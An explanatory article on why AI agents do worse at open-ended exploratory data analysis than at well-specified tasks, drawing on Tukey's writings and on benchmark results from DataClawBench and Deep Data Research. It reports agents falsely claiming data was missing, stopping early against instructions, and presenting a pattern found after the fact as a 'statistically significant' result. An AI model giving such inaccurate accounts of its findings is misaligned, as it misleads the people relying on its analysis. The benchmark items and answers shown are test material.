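# Why AI agents do worse at open-ended data exploration than at well-specified tasks, and what this means for self-improvement

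## Exploratory analysis, well-specified tasks and how agents are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps, running code and using software tools, with little or no human help. Agents have become good at analysing data when someone has specified what to find out, which data to use and how to tell whether the result is good enough. They tend to do worse when they have to decide some of this themselves. This difference matters for exploratory data analysis (EDA), which means examining data to learn what they contain and which questions are worth asking, before anyone has chosen a hypothesis. It also matters for whether AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, because much of research is deciding what to investigate.

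### How an agent works on data

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes agents from assistants by who chooses the steps. An assistant carries out one request and a person decides what comes next, whereas an agent chooses its own sequence of actions and keeps working on the files or databases it can access.

*InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a worked example. The agent receives a file of countries with columns for happiness rank, GDP per capita and life expectancy. Its task is to determine whether GDP per capita and life expectancy have a linear relationship, and how well a straight line fits. The agent writes a plan in words, then a short Python program that loads the file, fits a line to the two columns and prints R-squared, the share of the variation in life expectancy that the line accounts for. A sandbox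 (an isolated environment for running code safely) runs the program and returns 0.6666. The agent reports an R-squared of about 0.67 and calls it a poor fit.

On harder tasks, the agent repeats the same loop of planning, writing code, reading the output and choosing the next step many times. It repairs its code when it gets an error message, but when the output contains a strange value, it may either inspect the column the value came from or carry on. The agent had little to decide on the happiness file because the question named both columns and the statistic to report.

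### Exploring and confirming

The American statistician John Tukey named exploratory data analysis and supplied much of the argument for it. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey (1962) complained that many of his colleagues had come to equate statistics with optimization. In his account, work on a new problem starts when someone recognises the problem and tries one technique on it. Others then try competing techniques and compare them roughly. People optimize by a precise criterion only later, and Tukey thought such a criterion was inadequate because it was precise. He wanted more effort to go into the early stages. This is why he held, in his best-known maxim, that "an approximate answer to the right question" is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

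In the same paper, Tukey separated indications, which are things the data suggest, from conclusions, which answer questions chosen in advance and have a known error rate. He observed that physicists go over the same data from many points of view and treat what they find as something to test in another experiment. They can explore this freely because they do not require the data that suggested an idea to prove it as well.

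Tukey's 1977 textbook describes exploration as "detective work" in its opening sentence, which Friendly (2022) quotes in *Rememberances of Things EDA*. Tukey (1980) added in *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing* that a good detective finds many clues, some of them misleading. Confirmatory analysis, by contrast, needs data that nobody has explored yet and usually an analysis already specified by earlier exploration, theory or practical purpose. Separating the two let exploration proceed freely and left the systematic weighing of evidence to confirmation, as Hoaglin (2003) explains in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*.

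Tukey (1980), in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, wrote that "Finding the question is often more important than finding the answer", and that confirmatory analysis is easier to computerize than exploratory analysis. He still expected computers to take over some of the choices about what to do next. In the paper on styles of analysis, he rejected as heresies both the idea that the analyst should specify every step and the idea that a software package should take the data away and return the answers. He thought the right distance between human interventions would grow slowly over the decades. He was judging the software of 1980, so his view is not evidence about language models, though it describes the present disagreement rather well.

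Some statisticians reject the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, argues that graphs, the usual tool of exploration, and p-values, the usual tool of confirmation, are both ways of checking a model. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model being tested were true, and a graph surprises people when it differs from what they expected. The argument is persuasive about the tools, but the two kinds of analysis still differ in whether someone fixed the question before looking at the data.

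### What a task can leave open

A well-specified task fixes the question, the relevant evidence and the test of success before work starts. An open-ended task leaves at least one of these for the agent to settle. Suppose a company gives an agent a table of last year's orders, with columns for date, region, product line, gross revenue, net revenue, discount and returns. Requests about this table can differ in which of the three they leave open.

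| Request | Question | Relevant evidence | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute mean revenue by region, using the net revenue column." | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: the numbers match or they do not |
| "Which region earned most per order?" (no notes on the columns, some orders entered twice) | Fixed | Open | Fixed: one region is the right answer |
| "Forecast next quarter's net revenue by region from this column, well enough to plan stock." | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
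| "Find a pattern in this cleaned table. It counts if it holds in this year's orders too." | Open | Fixed | Fixed |
| "Tell me what matters here." | Open | Open | Open |

Some questions have a right answer, but the agent has to work out which data to count. To calculate revenue, for example, it may have to notice that the gross figure includes orders customers later returned and that some rows are duplicates. Code that corrects neither problem still runs without an error and prints a plausible number. DataClawBench, a 2026 benchmark, isolates this difficulty by testing agents on the same questions with and without guidance about the data.

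For the forecast, the agent has to judge whether it costs more to guess too low, which leaves shelves empty, or too high, which leaves stock unsold. It also has to decide when the forecast is good enough to stop. A manager who asked for an average error below 5% would have spared the agent these judgments, but might have picked the wrong measure. The request for a pattern that holds again this year has a clear test, but a dull finding, such as December outselling February in both years, can pass it.

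An agent asked to "tell me what matters here" has to decide for itself what to look for. It could report that the north leads in revenue, that returns of one product doubled after a price cut, or that half of June's data is missing. All three could be true, but which of them matters depends on what the company already knows and what it can change, and that information isn't in the table.

These are matters of degree, and knowledge of the field can fill many of the gaps. Testini and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme by De Bie and colleagues that sorted data-science tasks by how open-ended they are and how much they depend on context. Under that scheme, building predictive models is easier to automate because it scores low on both.

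Open-ended work also contains a great deal of well-specified work. In *Data analysis, computation and mathematics*, Tukey (1972) contrasted data investigation, which most real data require, with data processing, which most statistical theory was about. He added that large parts of investigation are themselves processing. An agent asked to "tell me what matters here" will probably compute mean revenue by region at some point. It can therefore do every computation correctly and still fail the overall task because it chose the wrong computations.

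### Why exploration produces false finds

Looking around in data has a statistical cost, which is easiest to see where there is nothing to find. Suppose the company sells five product lines in four regions, which makes 20 combinations, and that revenue in each differs from the year before only by chance. The agent tests every combination for a change at the 5% level, meaning that when no real change exists the test still reports one in 5% of cases. A single test correctly stays silent with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all 20 stay silent with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one "finding" in pure noise is therefore

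1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

On average, the agent will turn up one false finding. In practice, checks on the same table are correlated, since a bad month in the north affects all its product lines. This correlation changes the 64% chance of at least one false finding, but not the average number.

Testing each combination at a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5% brings the chance of any false find back to just under 5%. But the stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, and the correction works only if someone knows how many looks there were. That number is hard to track when agents do the analysis, because a few lines of code can test every pair of columns in a large table within seconds. If the final report shows only the most striking result, the reader can't tell whether it came from one test or a thousand. Choices made without a formal test also count as looks, such as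 splitting the year at May because a chart seemed to bend there.

Hagen (2018) explains in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* that a test can separate signal from noise only if the researcher specified the signal independently of the data, so a second test on the same data does not help. Hagen would therefore require two samples, one for exploring and one for confirming. If a dataset is large enough, a single sample can be split in two. A chance pattern found in the first half then has only a 5% chance of passing one preplanned test on the second. On Tukey's account, a good explorer collects plenty of false leads, so they are not a sign of bad exploration. The mistake is to report an indication as a conclusion, which an agent can avoid by holding back some data for confirmation or by saying that a pattern is untested.

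### How researchers score agents

The simplest way to score an agent is to compare its answer with a known correct one. In DA-Code, one of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that Testini and colleagues describe, a program checks whether the agent's table, chart data or text file matches a reference file on everything the instructions specify. The program scores predictive models on data the agent has not seen. Such checks are easy to run and repeat, and developers can also use them as training signals, known as verifiable rewards. They require a task with one right answer or one agreed measure.

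Planting hidden facts in the data lets a benchmark give agents an open-ended task and still grade them against a list of answers. InsightBench has 100 tables of 500 synthetic entries each, with 475 insights planted in them. The agent receives a table and a vague goal, such as analysing trends in incidents, and its score depends on how many of the planted insights it recovers. This is a clever compromise, but it measures whether agents find what the designers thought to plant. Unless the score also penalizes false findings, it can reward an agent for reporting everything it sees.

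A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader uses to mark a piece of work. ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks drawn from published papers, gives marks for loading the data, processing it, modelling or plotting, and formatting and saving the output. Rubrics allow partial credit, unlike exact matching, but they also reflect their writer's idea of how the work should be done. Testini and colleagues object that ScienceAgentBench's rubric divides the task into the steps a human would follow, so an agent that took a better route could lose marks.

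When wording varies too much for a program to compare answers, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. DiscoveryBench uses GPT-4 to check whether an agent's claim matches a reference finding in its context, its variables and the relationship between them. This task is fairly narrow because the judge is given the reference. Without one, the judge has to recognise good analysis, which is close to the ability being tested. In a pilot by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's grades on open-ended data questions agreed with those of human experts 67% of the time. That figure is from 2024, and newer judges are very likely better. Human graders avoid this circularity, but they cost more and other researchers cannot easily reproduce their grades.

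Scoring therefore gets harder as a task leaves more open. If only the evidence is open, the grader can clean the data once and reuse the resulting answer. If the question is open, it has many good answers, and any list of them will be incomplete. If the test of success is open as well, the grader has to choose one, and two competent graders may choose different tests.

Hu and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2024 and solved it by making the questions well-specified. They collected 124 data files from GitHub and had GPT-4 write open-ended questions about them. GPT-4 then added constraints and an answer format until each question had a single answer that a program could check. One question was about outliers in a column of credit limits. The added constraint defined an outlier as a value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the required answer was the number of outliers,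 which was 1.

A different definition of an outlier could have given a different count. Hoaglin describes Tukey's rule, which flags values that lie beyond the quartiles by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. Tukey meant the rule to pick out values for further investigation, but the benchmark task ends once the agent has counted them. The "poor fit" verdict on the happiness file also depends on a definition. Many social scientists would be pleased with an R-squared of 0.67, so the task must set a cut-off for "poor" to be the only right answer.

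The conversion worked, and human experts checked the questions, constraints and answers. Their ratings also show how far it moved the tasks from ordinary practice. The GPT-4 questions averaged 4.74 out of 5 on whether their constraints were strict enough to force a unique answer, compared with 4.14 for questions written by human experts. The team also left out charts, because a question that needs one can hardly have a closed answer. Tukey, in a passage that Hagen quotes, called the "picture-examining eye" "the best finder we have" of the unexpected. Testini and colleagues point out that language models may not need pictures for this, since they may be able to read large tables directly. Either way, a benchmark of closed questions cannot show whether an agent would notice something nobody had asked about.

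Most other benchmarks of the period had the same limit. Testini and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, listing 34 evaluations of assistants and agents, and named only three studies that gave prominence to open-ended, exploratory work. They attributed the shortage partly to the difficulty of simulating clients and businesses, and partly to the difficulty of scoring exploratory activities, which "lack a fixed ground truth". High scores on these benchmarks were therefore mostly earned on well-specified tasks. A low score on an open-ended task is ambiguous, because the analysis may have been poor or may have been good in a way the grader did not foresee.

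## DataClawBench: the same questions with and without guidance about the data

*DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents that know exactly what they have to find out but not where to look. It has 492 questions of the kind that clients put to a financial think tank, each with one right answer. The agent receives the question and a folder of about 2.06 million records. It gets no guidance about the data, meaning advance information on which sources matter, what the columns mean and where the data are faulty.

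Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory data analysis, but they use the term more narrowly than Tukey did. The question and the test of success are fixed, and only the choice of relevant evidence is left open. Researchers can therefore change the guidance while keeping the questions the same.

### The data and the questions

The records come mainly from 2022 and fill 18 tables. Most describe companies, including their industry and province, yearly revenue, assets and patents, and competitive strengths. Other tables hold national and provincial statistics for each Chinese industry, and a smaller set covers government policies on science and technology. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the data's original faults, such as missing values, inconsistent units and ambiguous names. They also replaced the company names with invented ones and altered the last digits of the figures. These changes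 protect the companies and make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

One easy question is whether a certain company's revenue is higher than the total revenue of its industry in its province. A harder one is which three manufacturing industries would lose the most profit margin if the government cancelled all national tax incentives for research. Reference solutions take between two and nine steps. Mostly numerical questions count as easy if they take two or three steps, medium if they take four or five, and hard if they take six or more. Experts judged the difficulty of questions that depend on long policy texts. The benchmark has 131 easy, 286 medium and 75 hard questions.

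The experts wrote and solved the questions on a cleaned copy of the data, while the agents worked with the raw files and had 20 minutes per question. We therefore can't infer from the experts' answers how well a person would do under the agents' conditions.

### One question from start to finish

In one medium-difficulty question, the agent has to find the 2022 asset turnover (revenue divided by total assets) of ZEEKR, a Chinese electric car maker, and say how far it is from the median of China's car industry. ZEEKR's figures are on the web, which agents may search for this category of question. The reference solution has four steps: compute ZEEKR's ratio, list the car makers in the folder, compute the median of their ratios, and subtract.

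Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, solved this in 29 steps. It first listed the folder and read the first rows of six tables. It then searched for ZEEKR under several spellings, found nothing, and concluded that the company names were anonymized, so it searched by industry and found 242 matches.

The folder also contained industry medians for revenue and for assets. Claude recognised that dividing one median by the other does not give the median of the companies' ratios, so it wrote a program to compute each ratio separately. The program ran without an error and returned a median of 51,601.32. No industry has revenue fifty thousand times its assets, so Claude checked the columns again. It found that some amounts were in yuan and others in units of up to ten million yuan. After converting them to the same unit, it got a median of 0.59 across 230 companies.

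Claude failed several times to fetch ZEEKR's accounts from the web before it found revenue of 31,899 million yuan and assets of 19,477 million. The ratio of revenue to assets is 1.64, which is 1.05 above the median. Both numbers match the reference answer. Claude then checked the arithmetic twice more, which accounts for some of the extra steps. It spent most of the others working out things that a note about the data would have covered, mainly the invented names and the mixed units.

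### Results for eight models

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use files, code and the web. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 76.8 | 62.2 | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 67.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 | 45.8 |
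| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 62.6 | 37.2 | 19.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (Alibaba) | 45.0 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 45.0 | 35.8 | 8.9 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 41.2 | 22.6 | 14.0 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 23.1 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| Mean | 50.9 | 37.7 | 17.5 | 38.2 |

GLM-5 also judged the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. It ranked sixth, which does not suggest that it favoured its own answers, and a judge comparing two numbers has little opportunity to do so.

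The steep fall from easy to hard questions could occur even if exploration doesn't break down, because errors that accumulate over a long task would produce a similar fall. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 73% to 81% of tasks with two or three steps, 59% to 66% of those with four or five, and 39% to 53% of those with six to nine. Claude's three scores all fall within these ranges. The fit is rough, since experts graded some of the questions by judgment, but the fall alone still isn't enough to show that missing guidance is the cause.

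GPT-5.4 came last, but it ran with its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's default setting. It would probably have done better with reasoning on. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), another test of data agents, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points when its reasoning effort went from low to medium. GPT-5.4 also did worse on easy questions than on medium ones, so something other than difficulty lowered its score.

Newer models do better. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, reran all 492 questions in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 71%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 66% and GPT-5.5 63%. The best score rose about nine points in five months. Some of that rise may come from a different agent program, which instructed the models to keep working until they had computed the answer. GPT-5.4, the only model in both studies, scored 28% in this program, not far above its 23.4%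 in May.

Sourati and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 answered 24% of tasks across their five benchmarks without using any tools, which helps explain its low scores. GPT-5.5 did so on 54% of tasks. More reasoning did not reliably fix this.

### Measuring progress when the answer is wrong

An agent that gets four steps right and the last one wrong scores zero, as does an agent that never opens a file. To tell these failures apart, Zhang and colleagues gave each question milestones, intermediate results that a correct analysis is expected to reach. They used GLM-5 to judge from the record of each failed run which milestones the agent had reached. They then calculated two measures from these judgments.

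The goal progress rate is the share of a question's milestones that the agent reached. Temporal progress efficiency, or timeliness, measures how promptly the agent reached them. It is the average weight of the milestones reached. A milestone has full weight if the agent reached it within the number of steps in the reference solution, and its weight shrinks by a constant factor with every extra step.

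Suppose a question has four milestones and a five-step reference solution, and the decay factor is 0.9. An agent reaches three of the milestones, at steps 3, 7 and 10. Its progress rate is 3/4 = 0.75. The milestone at step 3 is on time and has a weight of 1. The one at step 7 is two steps late and has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. The one at step 10 is five steps late and has a weight of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Timeliness is therefore

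(1 + 0.81 + 0.59) / 3 ≈ 0.80.

A missed milestone lowers the progress rate but does not change timeliness, so an agent can score well on timeliness by reaching one easy milestone and stopping. Kimi-K2.5 reached only 19.2% of the milestones on the questions it failed, compared with 45.1% for Claude, but their timeliness scores were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.59.

On questions they failed, models that worked longer generally made more progress, but the gain was small for the number of extra steps. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 stopped after about 12 to 19 steps and reached roughly 18% to 20% of the milestones, while Gemini, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Qwen took about 32 to 42 steps and reached between 22% and 34%. Claude got further than any of them with relatively few steps. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much any one of them would have gained from working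 longer.

Completing more of the expected steps doesn't always lead to more correct answers, either. Sourati and colleagues split the work between a planner and several specialist agents. The three strongest models then completed 11 percentage points more of the expected steps, averaged over three benchmarks including DataClawBench, but their accuracy, averaged over all five benchmarks, fell by 5 points.

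### Adding the missing guidance

To find out how much the state of the data mattered, Zhang and colleagues retested Qwen3.5-Plus on 30 questions it had failed, keeping the questions the same. They first removed the noise and the irrelevant sources, then also added a schema, which describes the tables and their columns.

| Data given to Qwen3.5-Plus | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
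| Noise and irrelevant sources removed | 20% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Schema added as well | 40% | 45% | 20% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise is the main obstacle on easy and medium questions, and that hard questions also demand more reasoning than the model can manage, even on clean data. The claim about hard questions is well supported. With the faults removed and the columns explained, Qwen still failed four-fifths of the hard questions and more than half of the others.

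The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because only questions that Qwen had already failed were included. Models' answers vary between attempts, so Qwen might also have solved some of these questions on a second attempt with the raw data. If success were pure luck, with the same chance on every question of a given difficulty, Qwen's success rate on that second attempt would match its original rate on all questions, which was 45.0% for easy questions, 40.0% for medium ones and 16.2% for hard ones. Those figures are close to the results with full guidance. At the other extreme, if Qwen failed the same questions every time, the whole improvement would be due to guidance.

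The truth is probably somewhere in between. Pure luck would have produced a better result in the middle row than Qwen achieved, which counts against luck as the full explanation, but a plain rerun on raw data would settle it. The difference between the middle and last rows is easier to trust, because both rows come from new attempts at the same 30 questions. The schema added 20 points on easy questions, about 12 on medium and 20 on hard. But the sample is tiny, and if each level had ten questions, a 20-point gain amounts to two questions.

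Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-5 and saw the same pattern, with larger gains on easy and medium questions than on hard ones. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to Qwen, but repeating the comparison does not solve the problem of choosing questions because agents had failed them.

Sourati and colleagues avoided that problem by running every task in their five benchmarks both with and without guidance. The guidance was a description of the data that a language model had written in advance. It explained what each table contained, which units it used, where values were missing and how the tables were related. It contained no answers, and the data stayed noisy.

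The effect of adding a description of the data depended on the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, two weaker models that tended to give up, gained 4.6 points on average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gained 3.0. The three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, barely changed, losing 0.4 points. These models normally inspect the data before answering, so they could find most of what the description contained without it. When given the description, they sometimes skipped the inspection, and on those runs their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Of 100 answers that went from right to wrong when Sourati and colleagues added the description, the agent had stopped checking in 25, and the description had misled it in only two.

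These results suggest that missing documentation explains little of what the best models of October 2026 still get wrong. Sourati and colleagues cite a similar finding from KramaBench, a benchmark of questions about large collections of files, where giving agents only the files they needed raised accuracy by at most 7%. Strong models might still gain from clean data, because an agent given a description of the data has to convert the units and discard the duplicates itself.

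### How runs fail

Most failed runs go wrong near the start. On easy questions, 76.4% of failures reached no milestone, and on hard ones 36.0% did. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the first milestone that Claude Opus 4.6 missed in each of its failures. On easy questions, 56% of these were lookups of a single fact about one named entity, such as a company's industry. On hard questions, the most common were finding and counting the policies that met some condition (47%) and counting or summing over a filtered group (30%). Both require the agent to select the right rows before doing any arithmetic.

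Agents tend to give up when a lookup finds nothing, but when a calculation goes wrong and still yields a plausible number, they tend to commit to that number.

A question about the food and drink industry shows the first of these. The agent has to find the company with the most Chinese invention patents, identify its province, and say which of two business strategies scores higher there. The right company has 644 patents and is in Beijing. Claude found it on its first sort of the table and finished in 20 steps, while MiniMax M2.7 took 42. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a company in Hubei with 324 patents, spent most of its 83 steps trying to assemble figures for Hubei, and reported that it had found no relevant data. Qwen3.5-Plus added up patents by province, chose Shanghai as a result, and also reported finding no relevant data. Kimi-K2.5 stopped after four steps without an answer. Four of the eight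 models answered correctly, which is what guessing would give on a question with two options, so the records of the runs are more informative than the score.

Reports of missing data are usually wrong. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash ended about 15% of their runs by reporting that data was missing. They had usually opened every type of source they needed, and at least one of the strongest models solved 80% of the same tasks. Claude also searched for ZEEKR and found nothing, but it treated the empty result as evidence about which names the data used and tried another approach.

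Plausible wrong numbers are harder to catch. One hard question asks for the top province in pharmaceutical manufacturing, scored on four indicators. For the policy indicator, the agent must divide each province's count of relevant policies by the national total for pharmaceuticals, which is 80. Claude instead used 602, the total for all industries in the same table, and named Jiangsu the winner with a score of 0.80. The reference answer is Shanghai, with 0.92. Claude reran the calculation for mainland provinces only, but it repeated the mistake, got the same result and submitted it. Unlike the absurd median in the ZEEKR question, this result gave no sign of an error.

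The figure of 602 cannot explain the wrong winner, although Zhang and colleagues blame it. The scoring rules rescale each indicator so that the lowest province gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Dividing every province's count by 602 instead of 80 shrinks all the counts by the same factor, so the rescaled scores stay the same. Some other step must have changed the ranking, possibly the handling of the research spending indicator, where Claude had noticed an average of 19,960% for one province and wavered over what to do about it. This mistake in a worked example is a reason for some caution about the failure statistics, which depend on a model judge to identify where each run failed.

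A few failures also come from the wording of the question. One question asks for "the difference between" the median operating profit in real estate and that in finance. Claude found both industries, converted two different units correctly and answered about 881 million yuan. Many people would have given the same answer, but it scored zero because the reference answer is that number with a minus sign. The benchmark subtracts the second industry from the first.

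Newer models still make the more serious error of selecting the wrong data. Sourati and colleagues examined the wrong answers that agents gave after inspecting the data, and found that strong and weak models failed in similar ways. They mostly chose the wrong slice of the data or misread documents and web pages, and rarely made arithmetic mistakes. Selecting the wrong data remained the most common error whether the setup described the data, divided the work among several agents or condensed the agent's record of its earlier steps.

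## Deep Data Research and repeated runs: agents that must find their own line of inquiry

Unlike DataClawBench, the Deep Data Research task in *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give agents a question to answer. An agent receives a database and the identity of one patient, person or company in it, and has to report whatever it finds. The paper distinguishes executional intelligence, how well an agent carries out an assigned task, from investigatory intelligence, whether it can decide for itself what to investigate.

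Most tasks require more than one of these abilities. The DataClawBench agents had to decide which tables to trust, and an agent that may investigate anything still has to write correct queries. Agents in Deep Data Research receive the name of a patient or company, which narrows their choice, and an instruction to begin, so the benchmark doesn't cover agents that stay idle without one. Within those limits, they decide what to investigate and when to stop.

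### A database and no question

| Database | What the agent can see | Subjects | Facts to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Records from a Boston hospital | 100 patients | 774 |
| GLOBEM | Data on movement, sleep and phone use | 91 people | 435 |
| 10-K | Financial statements of listed US companies | 100 companies | 849 |

A run starts with a prompt such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048" and a list of the tables. The agent can query the database and run Python programs, one step at a time. Its standing instructions don't suggest a topic, but they tell it to keep exploring and to finish only when "absolutely certain that no more information can be gathered". The number of rounds has no planned limit, though Liu and colleagues cut off looping runs after 100 rounds.

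In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated a hospital patient who had died at 77. It listed the tables, looked up his age and date of death, and then spent dozens of rounds on his admissions. By about the fiftieth round it knew that he had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Nobody had asked about strokes, but this finding gave Claude a reason to check the standard risk factors for one. A single query showed that doctors had recorded high blood pressure in all 18 of his admissions, diabetes in 17, heart failure in 15 and vascular disease in 9. Claude noted a high risk of stroke and wrote its report about a dozen rounds later.

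### Turning findings into something checkable

Each database comes with material that the agent never sees: doctors' notes, the written parts of annual reports, or answers to psychological surveys. For the hospital and company data, GPT-5 mini extracted facts from the text, such as a patient's main cancer diagnosis. More than fifty domain experts helped check that an agent could infer each fact from the data it sees. After a run, GPT-5 mini judges which facts the agent's findings support, and the score is the share of facts supported.

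The survey answers show, for example, whether a person's depressive symptoms improved, worsened or stayed the same during the study. GPT-5 mini has to pick one of these three outcomes using only what the agent found.

This is a good way to grade work that has no set question. Doctors and companies recorded these facts for their own reasons, whereas the patterns in InsightBench were planted. The judge also has a reference to compare with. Liu and colleagues checked the judge's grades against human ones and found agreement of about 90% on a measure where 100% is perfect.

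Some facts still seem hard to recover from the data. The checklist for AEP, an American electricity company, includes the fact that its earnings rose in 2024 mainly because of favourable tax rulings. Financial statements show the rise but are much less likely to reveal the rulings. A perfect score may therefore be impossible for any analyst, and Liu and colleagues report no human score for comparison.

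A checklist also can't include everything worth finding. To test whether the checklist was unfair to agents that pursued other questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare pairs of models and judge whose unlisted findings were more useful. The resulting ranking was close to the checklist ranking, which is reassuring, although GPT-5 mini had no reference answers to judge against.

False findings are a bigger problem, because an agent loses no points for one that matches nothing on the checklist. In one run on the phone data, an agent noticed a change on day 28 of 92 and split the record there. Phone unlocks had risen from 34 to 102 a day, and the distance the person travelled had more than tripled. In its final report, the agent called this a "statistically significant, clinically meaningful" transformation. The change may well be real, but the agent had picked day 28 because the data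 changed there, so in Tukey's terms it reported an indication as a conclusion.

### What the agents found and what they reported

Liu and colleagues tested 22 models, the strongest of them from late 2025. Each model wrote a short note after every round on what that round had revealed, and a report on the whole investigation at the end. Liu and colleagues scored the notes and the report separately. The table shows the percentage of facts that the notes and the report supported for six of the models. The overall score also includes the phone data.

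| Model | Hospital: notes | Hospital: report | Companies: notes | Companies: report | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.4 | 33.0 | 77.3 | 61.3 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 60.7 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.9 | 19.5 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 16.8 | 20.8 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

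Claude was the only model to score above 40% overall. The phone data contributed little to the differences between models. All scored between about 22% and 42% on it, and random guessing among three options would get 33%.

On the company data, agents often found facts but left them out of the report. DeepSeek's notes supported 61% of the facts, and its report supported 38%. Some of this gap comes from how it was measured, since dozens of notes contain more text than one report and the prompt for the notes asked for exact figures. But on the hospital data, several models' reports supported slightly more of the facts than their notes did, so measurement can't be the whole explanation. An agent that has followed a good line of inquiry can still fail to recognise which of its results matter.

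### Stopping early and staying shallow

Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of 206 missed facts from all the models and attributed 58% to insufficient exploration. In some cases the agent never opened the relevant table, mostly because it had stopped too soon, and in others it found the relevant data but did no further analysis. The lay summary of *Hunt Instead of Wait*, published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes models as "often stopping too early or falling into shallow and repetitive analysis". They stopped early even though they were instructed to finish only when they were certain.

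The other errors depended on how strong the model was. Stronger models tended to claim more than the data supported, as in the day-28 report. Weaker ones got stuck repairing their own code or dealing with missing values.

To describe shallow exploration more exactly, Liu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the database's fields that an agent looked at, and entropy, which shows how evenly it divided its attention among them. If a share pᵢ of its look-ups went to field i, and it opened n fields in all, then

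entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n.

An agent that makes 40 look-ups, ten in each of four fields, has an entropy of 1. If it makes 37 in one field and one in each of the others, its entropy is about 0.25. The Qwen and Gemini models tended to open few fields and divide their look-ups evenly among them, so they skimmed a small part of the database. Runs that avoided extremes on both measures found more facts, most clearly on the hospital data. This is only a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because an agent that has found a promising lead will tend to return to the same fields.

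### Giving the same model the questions

Liu and colleagues then turned each fact on the checklist into a question and asked Qwen3-Next to answer it. This test is the most direct evidence on how much it matters whether an agent is given a question.

| Qwen3-Next-80B | Hospital | Companies | Phone data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question, notes | 16.8% | 45.6% | 35.4% |
| No question, report | 20.8% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
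| Question given | 27.1% | 70.6% | 32.0% |

On the company data, the questions raised the score by 25 points over the notes and by almost 40 over the report. Qwen could evidently do much of the analysis but had not done it without the questions. On the hospital data, it still missed almost three-quarters of the facts even when told exactly what to look for. Most of its failures there must have another cause, such as weak analysis or facts that are hard to infer.

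The comparison probably overstates the effect of a missing question, even for companies. Each company has about eight or nine facts, so an agent spends far more effort in total answering a separate question for each than it does on one open exploration. Some questions also contain part of the answer. An agent asked "What were the main drivers of the company's improved earnings in 2024?" learns from the question that earnings improved and in which year. A fairer test would limit both versions to the same number of rounds and remove such hints.

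### Longer runs, more reasoning and better scaffolding

Stronger models generally explored for longer, and the number of facts that their notes supported rose with each round before levelling off. Some models stopped while their scores were still rising, but this is weak evidence that they stopped too early. Every round adds notes and removes none, so the total can hardly fall, and Liu and colleagues did not make agents continue after they chose to stop. How an agent uses extra rounds probably matters more than whether it takes them. The best models gained slowly at first and then quickly, and their late queries tested specific hypotheses, often returning little more than yes or no. Claude's query about stroke risk is of this kind.

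More reasoning changed how Qwen3-Next worked without clearly improving its results. On the company data, a larger reasoning budget raised its written reasoning from about 1 token (a word or part of a word) per round to 358, but it explored for only 12 rounds instead of 28. The score for its notes fell from 45.6% to 36.4%, while the score for its report rose from 31.1% to 37.3%. Scores on the other two databases changed by less than two points.

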